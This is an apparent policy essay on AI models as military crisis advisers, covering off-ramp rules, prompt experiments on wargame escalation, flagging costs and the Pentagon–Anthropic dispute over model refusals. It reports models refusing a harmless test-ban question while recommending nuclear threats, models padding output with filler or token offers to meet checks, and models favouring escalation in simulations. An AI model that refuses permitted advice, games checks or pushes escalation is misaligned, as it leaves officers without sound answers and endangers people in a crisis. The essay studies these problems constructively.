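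Khrushchev had publicly demanded much the same trade that morning, but most of Kennedy's advisers opposed it because they feared the reaction of Turkey and the rest of NATO. Kennedy could not easily accept the terms until there was a way to keep the Turkish part secret. He also prepared a fallback, which he never needed, in which a former UN official would ask the UN secretary-general to propose the trade publicly. The secrecy made Khrushchev look like the loser, and when his colleagues removed him two years later, Cuba was among their complaints.

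An off-ramp that said only "offer talks" would be too vague for the officer to use. In a usable version, the government might suspend patrols for 72 hours and give the search for wreckage as the reason. A named admiral would call the rival's regional commander on an existing line and propose that the rival describe the launch as an error and compensate the crew's families. Patrols would resume after the 72 hours, with or without an agreement.

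### Pairing each escalatory option with an off-ramp

A rule that every escalatory option must come with an equally detailed de-escalatory one would make software produce such plans. If the plan for the launcher strike lists who acts, when, with which forces, what the rival will hear, its downsides and what follows if it fails, the off-ramp must list the same things. Detail should be measured by completed items, because a model can easily match a word count with filler.

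A model could still complete every item with a token offer that no rival would accept. To guard against this, an analyst or a second model, briefed on the rival's interests, could state what the rival would need before accepting. Models seem able to write conditional offers when the format allows it. When Jensen and colleagues let models reject the listed options in a sample of arms-control questions, the models proposed conditional cooperation in all 14 rejections. Requesting the off-ramp separately, without any instruction to win, may also help, since the objective may have driven the escalation in League and Dawson's game.

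A list of off-ramps kept inside a ministry signals nothing to a rival unless it leaks, and nobody has to send the offer. That is one reply to strategists such as Richard and Peters, who might object that planning to step back signals weakness. An offer can also accompany a threat, as it did in 1962. CNA (2020) lists off-ramps, or "palatable alternative outcomes", among the four tools of escalation management, alongside deterrence operations, military force and messaging. A rival that knew about the rule might hold out for a better offer, which is a good reason to keep the drafts secret.

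The rule could also bias the adviser towards concessions, which would be dangerous if the rival is an aggressor that will accept them and demand more. It should therefore require the model to describe the off-ramp in detail, but allow it to rank the off-ramp last and explain why. The rule covers only off-ramps because models have erred towards escalation, and none chose a concession in Payne's tournament. If later models begin to leave out force, a ministry should instead require them to describe an option that uses it.

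### Whether a prompt can reduce escalation

In the closest published test of such a rule, Elbaum and Panter reran the eight-nation simulations with small changes to the prompt or settings. They ran each treatment 10 times on Mistral-7B, a small open model. The temperature setting controls how random a model's output is.

| Treatment | Average escalation score per nation | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt, temperature 1.0 | 6.37 | |
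| Added a short summary of escalation research | About 5.9 | −8% |
| Made the model write about balancing its aims against unwanted adversary responses | 4.61 | −28% |
| Lowered temperature to 0.01 | 3.33 | −48% |
| Made the model write about de-escalation before acting | 2.76 | −57% |

Making the model write about de-escalation helped much more than giving it background knowledge about escalation, which helped little. This somewhat supports requiring an off-ramp in the output instead of adding theory to the prompt.

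The effects are large, but the evidence for them is thin. The baseline games contained about six nuclear actions in total, and the games with the de-escalation prompt contained none. But a model that used nuclear weapons in about a quarter of its games would still have about a 5% chance of using none in ten games (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05). Scores also rose during the games under every treatment, reaching 6.5 on the last day even with the de-escalation prompt, compared with 11.1 without it. The study did not measure whether nations achieved their aims, so a model that did nothing useful could have scored well. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict such models in national security work are premature, but results from one small model are not enough to establish that.

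They chose Mistral-7B as a hard test because it had little safety training, and they expected better-trained models to be easier to control. But many current models already reason at length before they answer, so telling them to reflect may help less. It can also backfire, as it did when Touchent told Claude Sonnet to write out its full analysis in English. That instruction did not mention de-escalation, so the subject of the reflection may matter more than its length.

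Low temperature may not carry over either, since it mainly makes a model repeat its most likely answer, which can be aggressive. In the nuclear benchmark, models that answered consistently were not always restrained.

Better reasoning doesn't seem to solve the problem. Fujimoto and Benz cite a 2025 study of 12 models, including Claude 3.5 and OpenAI's o1, in which stronger reasoning did not reduce catastrophic choices. None of these newer studies retested the de-escalation prompt, so a ministry would have to test it on the model it plans to use.

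### The cost of too many flags

Most flags will be wrong if reckless recommendations are rare. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 recommendations are reckless, and the checks catch 90 per cent of them but wrongly flag 10 per cent of the rest. The software then flags 9 reckless recommendations and 99 acceptable ones, so only about 8 per cent of the flags are right (9 ÷ 108). At ten minutes per flag, staff would spend 18 hours reviewing flags, including 16.5 hours on false alarms.

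Officers would soon learn to click past the warnings. If they read only half of them, they would give proper attention to 4.5 of the 10 reckless recommendations. A less sensitive test that caught 70 per cent and wrongly flagged 2 per cent would produce about 27 flags, 7 of them correct. If officers read all 27, this test would prevent more harm than the more sensitive one.

A second reviewer can also help. If an analyst upholds 90 per cent of the correct flags and dismisses 90 per cent of the false ones, about 8 correct and 10 false flags remain, so 45 per cent of the remaining flags are correct. This assumes the analyst's errors are independent of the software's. A second run of the same model would not make independent errors.

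Mistaken refusals are worse because they leave the officer without an answer. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on 519 multiple-choice questions about the law of war, rules of engagement and military ethics. No model refused more than 1.7 per cent of the questions, but the refusals tended to fall on high-consequence ones, such as when a unit may use force. Terms such as "engage" and "hostile intent" appeared to trigger some refusals. The questions were screened to avoid violence, so models might refuse real staff requests more often.

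Models rarely refused in the nuclear benchmark, and one of those refusals was badly misplaced. GLM-4.7, which recommended nuclear threats most often, declined to advise whether Russia should join a treaty banning nuclear tests. A model that refuses because of a question's topic can withhold advice that would make a crisis safer, while still recommending threats.

### Who decides what a model may decline

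Most of the public rules on military refusals are American, and a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, the developer of Claude, has drawn the most attention to them. A developer can restrict a model through training, monitoring software or a contract. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the restrictions on Claude Gov, the version for national security users. Its monitoring software scored prompts for risk but could not block them, and Anthropic could not see the scores. The usage policy, which Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing, allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Neither ban would have covered advice on whether to strike the battery.

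On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, ordered that its AI contracts include "any lawful use" language. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. It argued that Claude could not carry out such warfare reliably and that existing law did not anticipate surveillance with AI. Hegseth told the company that other vendors had never raised these concerns and would never hold a veto over the department. Anthropic had until 27 February to accept his terms, and it refused. That day President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth then designated the company a supply chain risk.

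Two courts have reached different results under different laws. On 27 August the California court ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a separate designation under a broader 2018 law. The majority noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped tasks requested by government users (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). The California court described a 2025 episode in which the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and Anthropic worked to fix the problem.

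The appeals court did not require a bad motive. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes its view that the legal definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The dissenting judge thought the law did not cover a contractor openly enforcing limits on use. On 13 October, Anthropic asked for a rehearing, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to grant one.

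If the ruling stands, a developer that trains a model to decline reckless options could receive a similar designation, because a refusal denies the user a function. A flag is probably safer legally, since the officer still gets the answer.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys technology for much of the federal government, also limits the terms vendors can impose. An early draft of its AI contract clause, *Proposed Government AI System Terms and Conditions*, stated that an AI system "must not refuse" requests because of a vendor's discretionary policies, though vendors would not have had to retrain their models. The final clause took effect on 19 October 2026. According to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, it overrides conflicting vendor policies and terms of service.

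The clause also contains something close to a duty to flag. Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that models must acknowledge uncertainty when reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. Vendors have seven days to report any material change that weakens a model's safety guardrails.

"Any lawful use" terms allow a model to decline the ultimatum, which is unlawful. They are harder to reconcile with declining an act that is lawful but extremely dangerous. A ministry could avoid this conflict by writing its own rules for when the model should decline, because the limits would then be the customer's and not the vendor's.
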